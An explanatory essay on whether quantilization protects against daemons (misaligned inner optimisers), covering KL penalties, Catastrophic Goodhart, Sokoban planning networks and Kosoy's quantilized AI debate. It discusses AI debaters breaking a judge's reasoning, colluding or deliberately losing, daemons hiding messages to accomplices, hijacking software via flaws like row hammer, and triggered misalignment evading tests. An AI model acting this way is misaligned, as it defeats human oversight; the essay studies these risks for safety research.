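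The general pattern starts with an imperfect search. Some feature of the search space exploits the imperfection, and a feedback loop then favours features that exploit it better. Wentworth gives three examples from outside computing:

- Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy, but energy barriers block some of the routes. Early in the history of life, some chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves.
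- Evolution selects organisms that reproduce well, but some gene variants bias the process that decides which variant an organism inherits. A gene that favours male offspring can spread until the species dies out. A reader doubted this, since a shortage of females should favour genes for daughters, but then found that it can happen if the gene is on the Y chromosome.
- A company looks for profitable actions by trying what appeals to its managers. The managers may prefer actions that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers.

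Wentworth's pattern needs a second selection process, in which bumps effectively compete to control the ball. An ordinary local minimum, where the ball gets stuck in a hollow, is not enough. A reader gave the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that developed its own heuristics. One heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics. The reader concluded that this was probably just a local optimum, because nothing better at the same trick seemed likely to replace it.

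Wentworth has no firm view on whether the resulting "demons" are intelligent. Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not necessarily an optimiser, and many of Wentworth's demons would not count as daemons, meaning optimisers with their own aims. The account still explains how a search could begin to favour something other than its official objective. Wentworth does not know which properties of a search space make this happen, but suspects that a bump's ability to steer the ball has to persist as the ball moves. If the surface were random noise, the influence of the current bump would not help predict that of the next.

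### A toy landscape

In February 2020, a reader of Wentworth's post built a small mathematical model in which such a feedback loop appears. Gradient descent moves a point with 17 coordinates, x₀ to x₁₆, in order to minimise

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x), summing over j from 1 to 16.

The first term rewards the search when it increases x₀. Each "splotch" is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random sine waves. Its strength depends on one coordinate, so the seventh splotch gets stronger as x₇ moves away from zero. The constant ε is 0.0025, so the hills are faint at first. At x₇ = 10, the multiplier on the seventh splotch is 0.025, and it doesn't reach 1 until x₇ = 400.

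A ridge in the seventh splotch may happen to turn some of the movement along x₀ into movement along x₇. This strengthens the splotch, which then diverts more of the movement and grows stronger still. Other splotches may do the same, and the one with the strongest push should dominate.

The search takes 5,000 steps of equal length, with some random noise. For about the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rises steadily and the other coordinates wander. Then a combination of splotches begins to reinforce itself and grows rapidly. By about step 4,000, the point is stuck in a valley and x₀ almost stops rising.

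The model shows that a very simple search can be captured in this way, but it reveals little about neural networks. Nothing in any of its runs makes plans or represents a goal. Its author built the strengthening effect into the formula, called the model "pretty contrived", and said it did not shed much light on how common such loops are. The published charts come from a single run. A reader reproduced the effect with one splotch and a larger ε, and suggested that the point might catch on the first slanted ridge it meets, with no competition between ridges. The author had seen the lack of capture with some random seeds as a sign of selection, but the reader replied that one of those seeds was a special case, with the ridges exactly at right angles to x₀. A later run with 1,000 splotches also seemed to be heading for a minimum.

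A quantilizer would not get stuck in this landscape, because it doesn't follow a path that a ridge could steer. Suppose it draws points at random from a box in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1,000. The multiplier on each splotch is then at most 2.5, while x₀ can change the loss by 1,000, so nearly all of the best 1 per cent of points have a high x₀.

### Quantilizing over training runs

One reader pointed out that an algorithm searching offline can always undo its steps or start again somewhere else, so a demon can slow the search but can't trap it forever. Restarts also offer a practical way to combine training with quantilization. The designer trains 1,000 networks from different random starting points, ranks them by test score, and installs one chosen at random from the best 100. This procedure satisfies the 1/q bound with q = 0.1, where the base distribution is the distribution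 of networks that ordinary training produces.

If one training run in 1,000 produces a daemon, the chance of installing one is at most one in 100. But if nearly every run produces a daemon, quantilization gives no protection, because it limits only the final selection and not the much stronger optimisation inside each run.

Hubinger and colleagues divide the influences on mesa-optimisation into the task (the training data and the base objective) and the base optimiser (the learning algorithm and the network's architecture). Quantilizing over finished networks changes none of these. Replacing gradient descent with random sampling can leave the data, objective and architecture the same, but it changes the learning algorithm, and so removes any daemon that depends on a path of small improvements.

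On their account, a network becomes a mesa-optimiser when internal search is useful for solving its task. If planning is the most common way to perform excellently, a random sampler that keeps only excellent performers would tend to keep planners. A larger q reduces this tendency by also accepting weaker networks that rely on simple rules, if these are common enough. A different task or a more restricted architecture could also reduce it without quantilization.

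### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before the network reaches its best possible score. Like a larger q, it reduces optimisation but gives a worse score. However, limiting the number of training steps does not limit how much any probability can change.

Suppose the network chooses a dangerous action one time in a million. The action's log-odds (the natural logarithm of its odds) are then about −13.8. A single training step that raises the log-odds by 20 brings them to 6.2, and the network then chooses the action 99.8 per cent of the time. Training normally uses much smaller steps, but a small change to the weights can still have a large effect on behaviour. If the designer could guarantee that no step changed the log-odds of any action by more than 0.01, then 100 steps could make an action at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This bound would be like a quantilizer's,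 but it depends on the guarantee about each step, which ordinary early stopping doesn't provide.

Even this bound would apply only to the network's actions. Its internal workings might change into those of a daemon waiting for an opportunity while its actions stayed almost the same.

Stopping early could still prevent a mesa-optimiser if planning takes a long time to develop. The designer would have to know when planning develops and that the network is already useful before then. Stopping just after a mesa-optimiser forms is also risky. Hubinger and colleagues expect that enough training would make it score well on the training data, but say that early in training its objective could differ greatly from the base objective even on that data.

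### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a language model that already works reasonably well. To stop it from exploiting errors in the reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence,

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)),

where D(a) is the starting model's probability of choosing option a and P(a) is the new model's. This is an average of the log-ratio between the two, weighted by how often the new model chooses each option. The 1/q bound limits the ratio for every option separately. A KL limit allows a huge ratio for a rare option, as long as the new model doesn't choose it often enough to raise the average much.

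Suppose the starting model hands control to a maximiser one time in a million. If the new model does so more often but otherwise behaves the same, the divergence is as follows.

| New chance of handing over control | Increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 0.006 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 0.08 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 times | 1.06 nats |
| 1 in 5 | 200,000 times | 2.26 nats |
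| 1 in 2 | 500,000 times | 6.21 nats |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have a KL divergence of up to 2.3 nats from its base distribution, and it hands over control in at most one decision in 100,000. Another system with the same KL limit could hand over control in one decision in five.

Making handovers rarer in the base distribution helps much less under a KL limit than with a quantilizer. The quantilizer caps the chance of a handover at one in 1,000 if the base probability is at most one in 10,000. If the only constraint is a KL limit of 2.3 nats, guaranteeing the same cap requires a base probability of about one in 10¹⁰⁰².

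A penalty can be weaker still, because a high enough reward outweighs it. Making a one-in-a-million option certain produces a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. The best policy under a penalty is the Boltzmann optimiser described earlier, which multiplies the weight of each option by e^(U/β), where U is the option's reward and β is the penalty per nat.

The protection is better if the reward has a limited range. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, the best policy can't make any option more than e^(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.43, that limit is about 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the limit to about 22,000. These figures assume that training finds the exact optimum, which it generally doesn't.

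### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a KL penalty fails completely. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error in the reward. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Formally, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

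If the starting model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the probability of a reward above a very large threshold t to c/t. Since those rewards all exceed t, they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most roughly (c/t) · log(1/Pr(U > t)), which approaches zero as t increases because the tail is heavy.

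Suppose that c = 10 and that the original policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. At t = 1,000, the new policy gets such a reward 1 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gets one only once in 100,000 attempts and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, but these rewards still add at least 10 to the average. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became.

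If the high rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy has about the same average true value as the starting model, because it behaves like that model almost all the time. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds one depends on the details.

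They also prove a result that applies to quantilizers. Suppose a system draws from the starting distribution and, instead of penalising divergence, keeps only options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the starting distribution, because extremely high scores almost always come from one enormous error. A quantilizer with a tiny q would have the same problem. Its 1/q bound still holds for any fixed q, however, so it may achieve nothing useful, but it can't choose a rare disaster more than 1/q times as often as sampling from the starting distribution would.

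If the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it with a light enough tail, both methods can deliver as much true value as you like. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the errors are large for mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. The highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre options, so the average true value stays low even though the tails are light.

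To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, they scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

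This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any search to cover, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, such as financial returns. An agent that could break into the computer recording its reward might also create a heavy tail that wouldn't show up in a survey of ordinary outputs.

### Networks that learned to plan

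The best evidence that training can produce an internal planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network called a DRC, which updates its memory several times before each move. Its designers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, giving it rewards but no built-in model of how moves change the board.

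In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC on 250 million moves. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter each square, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and revised them when they ran into obstacles. Changing the internal activity to represent a different route could make the network follow that route.

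In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the box movements of a DRC with 1.29 million parameters up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the network's plan for a box, the next move changed as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move increased the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network had also learned to walk in circles at the start of some puzzles, which gave it time to improve its plan before it pushed a box.

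A network can have a plan without having searched for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting how good their results would be, and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not search in this way, because they couldn't find any internal estimate of each plan's value.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and reached a different conclusion. They identified 59 channels in the network's memory that store its intended routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other channels. Some of the network's weights extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Others send a negative signal back from an obstacle,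 which erases the last few steps of the route and lets another take over. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. The main features also appeared in four more networks that the team trained independently.

The 2025 study claims that this settles whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. The signals along a route work somewhat like a value estimate but differ from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the signals do not measure route length. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the team could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes.

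The network clearly plans, but it is less clear that it meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition of a mesa-optimiser. That definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and part of this network's preference is encoded in the timing of its calculations. There is also no sign that it optimises for anything beyond solving puzzles, so it is at most a harmless mesa-optimiser and not a dangerous daemon.

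Gradient descent trained the DRC to play Sokoban, a game that rewards planning, and produced a planner that nobody had designed. This weakens the case for relying on small networks or modest training. Yudkowsky's example of a safe search space allowed a trillion neurons, and the DRC has about a millionth of that number even if each parameter counts as a neuron. His example also excluded recurrent connections, which the DRC has, but the 2024 study also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a ResNet, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers.

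### Does more optimisation make daemons more likely?

The most direct test would be to train many systems for the same task with different amounts of optimisation and look for unwanted aims in each. Comparing reinforcement learning with quantilization at equal performance would also help separate the effect of step-by-step training from the effect of a high score.

The 2024 Sokoban study provides part of such a test, because it measured how much extra thinking time helped at different stages of training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones. Bush and colleagues found that internal plans emerged at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation. More training can therefore turn a network that doesn't plan into one that does, but planning doesn't increase steadily with training. Neither study looked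 for harmful aims.

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained into a narrow bad habit also behaves badly in unrelated situations. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide this behaviour behind contextual triggers. The model would then pass a test that doesn't include the trigger, and a quantilizer that ranked models by that test could not distinguish it from a well-behaved one. However, broad misbehaviour is weaker evidence of daemons than a mechanism like the one in the Sokoban network, because it doesn't show that a model searches internally for ways to achieve a goal.

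*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) does vary optimisation pressure and compares two ways of applying it. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to represent people's true preferences. Smaller proxy models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's judgements about which of two answers was better. The proxies were then used to select from 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts.

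The first method was best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with n up to 8,192. The second was exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring answers more weight and represents an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under both methods, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of judgements. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1 per cent under tilting. The researchers' theory implies that the KL limit should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because optimising harder risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

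The similarity between the two methods provides little evidence about daemons, because neither changed the weights of the model that wrote the answers. Tilting only reweighted answers that this model had already produced. Real reinforcement learning would have updated the weights thousands of times, and a new planner or a new aim could form during those updates.

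## A debate in which the AI's speeches and computations are quantilized

Training may produce a daemon inside a network before anyone uses the network. Kosoy's "autocalibrated quantilized debate" is meant to limit what such a daemon could do afterwards. Kosoy writes that quantilization "also protects us from Cartesian daemons". This seems to be the clearest claim that quantilization works against daemons, but she gives no proof.

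A Cartesian daemon can act only through a system's ordinary outputs, which in a debate are speeches. Kosoy's scheme must also handle non-Cartesian daemons, which act through the side effects of being computed, so it quantilizes both the speeches and the programs the system runs.

### The judge's ruling and the hidden cost

In an AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose the factory's owners ask whether a new control system is safe. One debater says it is, the other points to a valve that sticks in cold weather, and the judge has the valve checked. The judge might never have thought of the valve, but can still tell which debater was right about it.

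Kosoy worries that a superintelligent debater could attack the judge's mind instead of arguing. It might find words that stop the judge from reasoning even roughly rationally, so the opponent could not repair the damage with counterarguments. She calls such utterances "Lovecraftian", a term from horror fiction.

Kosoy treats this as a problem for quantilization. The proxy score is the judge's ruling, and the hidden cost measures how Lovecraftian an utterance is. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 if the utterance breaks the judge's reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then just the probability of a Lovecraftian utterance, and the usual bound becomes

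Q(Lovecraftian) ≤ D(Lovecraftian)/q.

Suppose one utterance in a trillion is Lovecraftian under the base distribution and q is one in a million. A quantilized speech then has at most a one in a million chance of breaking the judge's reasoning. For a debate with 20 such speeches, the chance is at most one in 50,000, as long as the base probability stays that low whatever the debaters have already said.

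An attack could also build up over several speeches, each harmless on its own. Unless each debater draws its whole strategy at once, the limits for separate choices multiply, so a particular sequence of five speeches could become up to 10³⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution.

### How the bound would apply to a daemon

Kosoy does not explain the step from Lovecraftian utterances to daemons. The missing argument probably runs as follows, although this is a reconstruction:

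1. A daemon arises in the part of the debater that predicts which speeches will win, so it controls the ranking.
2. Because it is Cartesian, it can affect the world only through the speeches that the debater delivers.
3. To do harm, it needs the debater to deliver a speech from some set X of harmful speeches.
4. The debater draws its speech from the top fraction q of the base distribution. The daemon can rank the speeches however it likes, but the 1/q bound holds for every ranking.
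5. The debater therefore delivers a harmful speech with a probability of at most D(X)/q, however intelligent the daemon is.

The argument is valid if the daemon cannot influence the base distribution, the random draw or the value of q. It is useful only if harmful speeches are rare in the base distribution. Speeches that would break a judge's mind are plausibly rare, but "The control system is safe" is an ordinary thing for a debater to say. If that statement is false and the owners believe it, the daemon has done harm with a speech whose base probability might be one half.

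Quantilization gives no protection against ordinary lies, so the other debater has to expose them, and it may not do so if the two cooperate. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no bargain can help both. Kosoy notes that the quantilized game is not exactly zero-sum, presumably because each debater's payoff also subtracts the hidden cost of its own speeches. Two similar debaters might then cooperate without communicating, each reasoning that the other will think the same way, which Kosoy calls superrational cooperation. She suggests designing the debaters to rule this out, or using a single AI that searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If both debaters were copies of one network, they might also contain the same daemon, which would have a strong reason to lose one side of the debate on purpose.

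The bound also limits how much information a daemon can send to an accomplice. A quantilized speech can carry at most log₂(1/q) bits that the daemon chooses, because its distribution can't diverge from the base distribution by more than that. At q = 0.001 the limit is about 10 bits. A hundred speeches could carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, enough for a password but not a large program.

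### Three ways to supply the speeches

Everything so far depends on the base distribution, for which Kosoy suggests three candidates. The simplest is the uniform distribution, which makes every message equally likely. There are about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters that use only the 26 letters and a space. If English carries roughly one bit of information per character, only about 10³⁰ of them read as English. The debater would need a q of about 10⁻¹¹³ to say anything intelligible.

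Even a q that small could be safe if Lovecraftian messages were rarer still. With a uniform distribution, safety depends on how many winning messages are honest and how many are Lovecraftian, and nobody knows how to count either kind. If 10²⁰ messages won with an honest answer and 10¹² won by breaking the judge's reasoning, a debater that picked at random from all the winning messages and no others would attack one time in 100 million.

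Kosoy's second candidate is a bounded simplicity prior. It generates speeches by running random programs and favours programs that are short and need little computation. Using it means assuming that such a program is unlikely to print a Lovecraftian utterance. This is plausible if an attack on a human mind requires detailed knowledge of the brain and a long search for the right words. However, the designers must decide how strongly to penalise length and computation, which Kosoy calls "truly a weakness of the protocol". She suspects that safety depends less on these settings than on q. She also hopes that brain science will eventually help designers choose settings that match the computational limits of human thought.

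The third candidate is a distribution of speeches by human debaters, which the system learns by imitation. People have argued for thousands of years without a known case of a speech destroying a listener's ability to reason, so Lovecraftian speeches should be extremely rare. But human debaters do flatter, mislead and frighten their audiences, so ordinary manipulation is not rare. Kosoy also warns that reliably predicting anything as rich as human speech may be infeasible.

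### Why a simplicity prior might be full of daemons

Paul Christiano has argued that the most famous simplicity prior, the Solomonoff prior, gives a lot of weight to programs containing intelligent agents that want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay based largely on his argument, explains that the prior assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols. That probability is the chance that a universal computer prints the string when fed coin tosses as its program. Each extra bit in a program halves that program's probability.

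Christiano imagines people predicting the data from a camera with this prior and basing economically important decisions on the predictions. An honest program for the task has to describe the laws of physics, then pick out this camera from everything else in the universe and describe how it works. Even picking out the Earth from all the planets adds to the program's length.

A malign program might work like this:

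1. It describes a simple universe, unrelated to the camera, and runs it for a very long time.
2. Intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
3. The inhabitants work out that their universe is simple, so whatever happens in it affects the Solomonoff prior.
4. They look for civilisations that use the prior to make important decisions, and find the camera.
5. They guess the simplest ways in which someone might read data out of their own universe, and put accurate predictions of the camera's data in those places.
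6. Once people rely on the predictions, the inhabitants change them to serve their own goals.

The program might be shorter than the honest program because it does not need to describe the camera, which the inhabitants find by reasoning. If only one civilisation in 1,000 tried this, that would add about 10 bits. Christiano thinks it plausible that such civilisations have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, once we ignore programs that do nothing interesting.

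If the honest program is 400 bits long and the malign one is 380, the malign program starts out about a million times more probable. More data doesn't change these odds as long as both programs predict perfectly.

A critic on the Alignment Forum objected that the inhabitants could not see which parts of their universe the computer prints, or know whether a given action would print a 0 or a 1. At most, they could infer that the output had matched some data stream in the outside world so far. The safest way to keep it matching would be to go on living normally, because an attempt at manipulation would probably just end their simulation.

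Christiano answers that the inhabitants don't need to know the exact output channel, because they can write to many simple ones at once. Acting at random would already give them some influence, and he expects deliberate planning to give them many orders of magnitude more. Another reader thought competition between civilisations with opposing goals would leave each with very little influence. Christiano's side replied that if there is enough competition to have this effect, the prior is already malign.

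Unlike Solomonoff's prior, Kosoy's limits computation. Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous amount of computation, so a strict limit would exclude programs that do this. A program that uses less computation might still contain agents, and people who discuss the subject have long treated it as an open question whether priors that favour fast programs have the same problem.

One commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argued that manipulation is possible only if understanding a prior well enough to control it takes less power than using it. Another replied that such gaps are extremely common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes manipulation of a bounded prior conceivable, but doesn't show how common it would be.

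The debater's speeches come from the prior, so it matters what share of the prior comes from malign agents. Suppose a billionth of it comes from agents that print speeches designed to break a human judge's reasoning. At q = 10⁻⁶, the debater delivers one of these speeches at most one time in 1,000. At q = 10⁻⁹, it might deliver only these speeches. A good answer that takes 100 bits to specify has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ under the prior, so the debater could not find it reliably without setting q far below 10⁻⁹. The agents would have difficulty knowing which judge they are addressing, although a prior that took account of the debate so far would give them some clues.

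### Imitation needs a predictor that is already safe

Using human speeches avoids drawing them directly from a simplicity prior, but the system still has to learn how people speak. It may do this by weighing many hypotheses, some of which could be malign. Let w be the total weight of the malign hypotheses, and H the probability that the honest ones give to harmful speeches. The malign hypotheses may predict nothing but harmful speeches, so

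Q(X) ≤ D(X)/q ≤ (H + w)/q.

If H is one in a trillion and q is 0.001, the limits are as follows.

| Weight of malign hypotheses (w) | Ceiling on the chance of a harmful speech |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1, so no limit |

Quantilization therefore protects against daemons here only if some other method has already made them very rare in the predictor. Kosoy acknowledges that the predictor needs "hardening" against daemons and lists three measures against Cartesian ones:

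- The system predicts only what would happen if it made no prediction. This prevents a malign hypothesis from using predictions that make themselves come true.
- It gives a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. If a malign hypothesis suddenly disagrees with the honest ones, the system's confidence should fall and it should stay silent.
- It uses a physicalist prior, which Kosoy promised to define later.

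She later added the note "Actually, this doesn't work", which seems to withdraw only the physicalist prior. The confidence threshold still works if honest hypotheses keep enough weight. If the system needs 99 per cent confidence, honest hypotheses can block a malign prediction by disagreeing with it when they have 5 per cent of the weight, but not when they have 0.1 per cent. Christiano's argument gives a reason to fear the second case, because malign hypotheses might start out much more probable than honest ones. A suitable physicalist prior could have corrected that imbalance, so without one the scheme needs another way to keep w small.

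### Letting the debaters decide when to stop

The designers also have to choose q. If it is too large, the debaters won't be good enough to describe a decisive act that would protect people from dangerous AI, such as building a different AI that is aligned with human interests, but if it is too small, they may attack the judge. Kosoy thinks a safe range exists because describing such an act should take less optimisation than finding a Lovecraftian utterance, which is the relative difficulty assumption applied to debate.

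She thinks people are unlikely to design Lovecraftian utterances in the foreseeable future, so if solving alignment is even harder, the situation is hopeless anyway. This may justify acting on the assumption that alignment is no harder, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. She also argues that people searching for such plans on their own don't worry about stumbling on a deceptive one that could survive expert criticism, and could hardly write one on purpose. This is better evidence, but human search is much weaker than the search the debaters would carry out.

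To find the safe range, the system works through a list of values for q, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, starting with one that is certain to be safe. At each value, the debaters argue about whether to move to the next. The system keeps moving until the answer is no, then uses the current q for a debate about the decisive act. The steps must be small enough not to skip the safe range. If that range runs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰, reducing q tenfold each time will reach it, but reducing q a millionfold each time will jump from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹².

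Kosoy expects the answer to change at the right moment because the debater who wants to stop can win by presenting a plan that is better than continuing. At first neither debater can find such a plan, so the case for continuing should win. Once one of them can, there is little reason to take the extra risk of continuing.

A mistaken no leaves the owners with a weak system that they have time to investigate, but a mistaken yes can take the system past the safe range, where a debater may break the judge's reasoning and make every later ruling unreliable. A daemon that wanted more freedom would therefore argue for yes. People often say yes to such questions, so the 1/q bound hardly limits such arguments, and the opposing debater again has to catch the deception.

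Running every debate might take too long, so Kosoy would train another system to predict the rulings. This should be easier than imitating a human debater, because a ruling is only a yes or a no, while a speech contains many details, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. A daemon in the predictor could lie about only one bit at a time, but each bit determines whether q is made smaller. Kosoy says the predictor also needs hardening.

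The debaters need to understand their judges. One option Kosoy mentions is to train good models of human judges by passive observation, then improve the debaters through actual debates. She calls this the opposite of MIRI's strategy of avoiding human models but thinks it is viable, even though a good model of the judge also makes attacks easier.

### Is q the right thing to adjust?

A reader replied that the hard part is defining the proxy score and the base distribution. Defining them means specifying where human judgements of "good" can be trusted, so the reader saw no reason to concentrate on q. Kosoy answered that the proxy score in a debate is well defined, because it is the judge's ruling, and that she had made concrete proposals for the base distribution. She concentrated on q because nobody had a comparable proposal for choosing it.

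The reader's concern is still justified, because the ceiling D(X)/q depends as much on D(X) as on q. If harmful speeches are 1,000 times as common as the designers believe, the effect on safety is the same as choosing a q that is 1,000 times too small. The designers can have a definite procedure for producing the base distribution without knowing how common harmful speeches are in it.

They also disagreed about whether changing the base distribution and proxy score is a more general method than changing q. Kosoy said it was not, because a quantilizer with an extremely small q chooses deterministically, and she thought no change to the base distribution and proxy score could reproduce that. This seems mistaken, because if the base distribution gives all its probability to the best option, a quantilizer chooses that option at any q. But the designer would need to find the best option first,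 so adjusting q still makes sense in practice.

The reader wanted to use debates to improve the base distribution over time, by sampling good debates slightly beyond what people can currently judge and learning from them. This could help the system handle new subjects, but it would weaken the bound. If the speeches selected in each round become the base distribution for the next, a speech can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as common after n rounds as it was at the start. With q = 0.1, six rounds allow a millionfold increase. The designers would need some independent check on the new speeches before adding them.

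The reader also worried that the system might lock in a bad proxy score or resist correction. Kosoy replied that the debates are separate transactions, so people can modify the AI between them. The debating procedure itself gives the AI no incentive to resist, and she expected quantilization to impede any daemon that tried. That impediment again depends on the base probability of what the daemon would have to say.

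### Quantilizing the programs that the system runs

The limit on speeches gives no protection against a non-Cartesian daemon, which could take control of the debate software and alter the procedure that chooses the speeches.

Kosoy's defence again relies on a machine-learning "core" that is too weak to contain such a daemon by itself. The daemon could then run only if the core started a program on the external computer, which she calls the "envelope", and the system can quantilize the choice to start one like any other choice.

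If at most a fraction p of the programs in the base distribution are dangerous, and the system quantilizes each choice of program, the probability that it starts a dangerous one in N choices is at most Np/q. With p = 10⁻¹⁵, q = 0.001 and a billion choices, that limit is one in 1,000. The system has to choose whole programs for this to work. If it wrote a 40-instruction program one instruction at a time and quantilized each instruction with q = 0.5, the program could be up to about a trillion times as likely as in the base distribution.

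The core also has to rank the programs without running them, because running a rejected program can do as much damage as running the chosen one. The core must therefore be intelligent enough to predict which computations will be useful, but too weak to attack the computer by itself. Kosoy assumes that the core meets both requirements and does not show that a real machine-learning system could.

She admits that a large q for computations may make the prediction system too weak to be useful. People know more about what makes a program dangerous than about what makes a speech Lovecraftian, so she hopes a more detailed prior could compensate. For example, the prior might give almost no probability to programs that write outside their own memory. The system could then use a smaller q without making such programs likely.

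The debate now has two values of q to adjust, one for speeches and one for computations. Kosoy suggests adjusting them together until neither can improve without making the other worse, then comparing the remaining trade-offs. The two interact because a system that can't run enough useful programs won't predict rulings well, which makes it harder to choose q for the speeches.

### Flaws that the designer's model leaves out

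The second of Taylor's February 2017 posts shows why dangerous programs are difficult to describe in advance. Taylor had argued in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* that an ideal agent might avoid daemons by learning everything its subagents know. In the second post, Taylor says that this probably isn't true in general, and that very efficient agents may have to tolerate some daemons and spend part of their resources on an "immune system" against them.

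Taylor considers an agent whose goals concern only an idealised computer. The agent might guard against subagents that exploit errors in its approximate calculations, because those errors exist on the idealised computer too. But its real memory chips may have a flaw called row hammer, in which heavy use of one part of the memory can disturb data stored nearby. The idealised computer doesn't have this flaw, so the agent has no reason to defend against it, and a daemon running on the real chips can exploit it.

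Unlike a list of forbidden attacks, quantilization's 1/q bound covers all dangerous programs, including those that exploit flaws nobody has thought of. If dangerous programs make up one in 10¹⁵ of the base distribution, the system is unlikely to choose one. But the designers may have underestimated how common they are, since anyone who has never heard of row hammer will count programs that exploit it as safe. A hardware fault could also change the random draw or the stored value of q, and then the bound would no longer apply.

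Taylor suggests that an agent designed to have little impact on anything might also have little impact on the physical world that its model leaves out. Another possibility is to give up some efficiency for better protection, but the loss could be large if a system has many layers. Taylor compares it to a society in which nations, cities, individuals and the parts of their cells each spend 10 per cent more on security. If each layer multiplies total spending by 1.1, ten layers multiply it by 2.6 and 50 layers by 117. The inefficiency from quantilizing every subagent's computations could compound in the same way.

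Taylor was unsure how realistic this comparison is. One reader doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons at all, noting that the human visual system never seems to try to take over. Another thought it fairly plausible that daemons would arise at every level, but unlikely that the overhead would be ruinous. The overhead would still be a serious obstacle to proving that a protected agent can be as efficient as an unprotected one.

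### Discarding malign hypotheses instead

Kosoy later proposed a different defence, which removes malign hypotheses before they can influence a choice. The system searches each hypothesis about the universe for its own "precursors", meaning agents that could have prevented the system from existing. It discards any hypothesis that includes a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. It then pursues the goals of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses.

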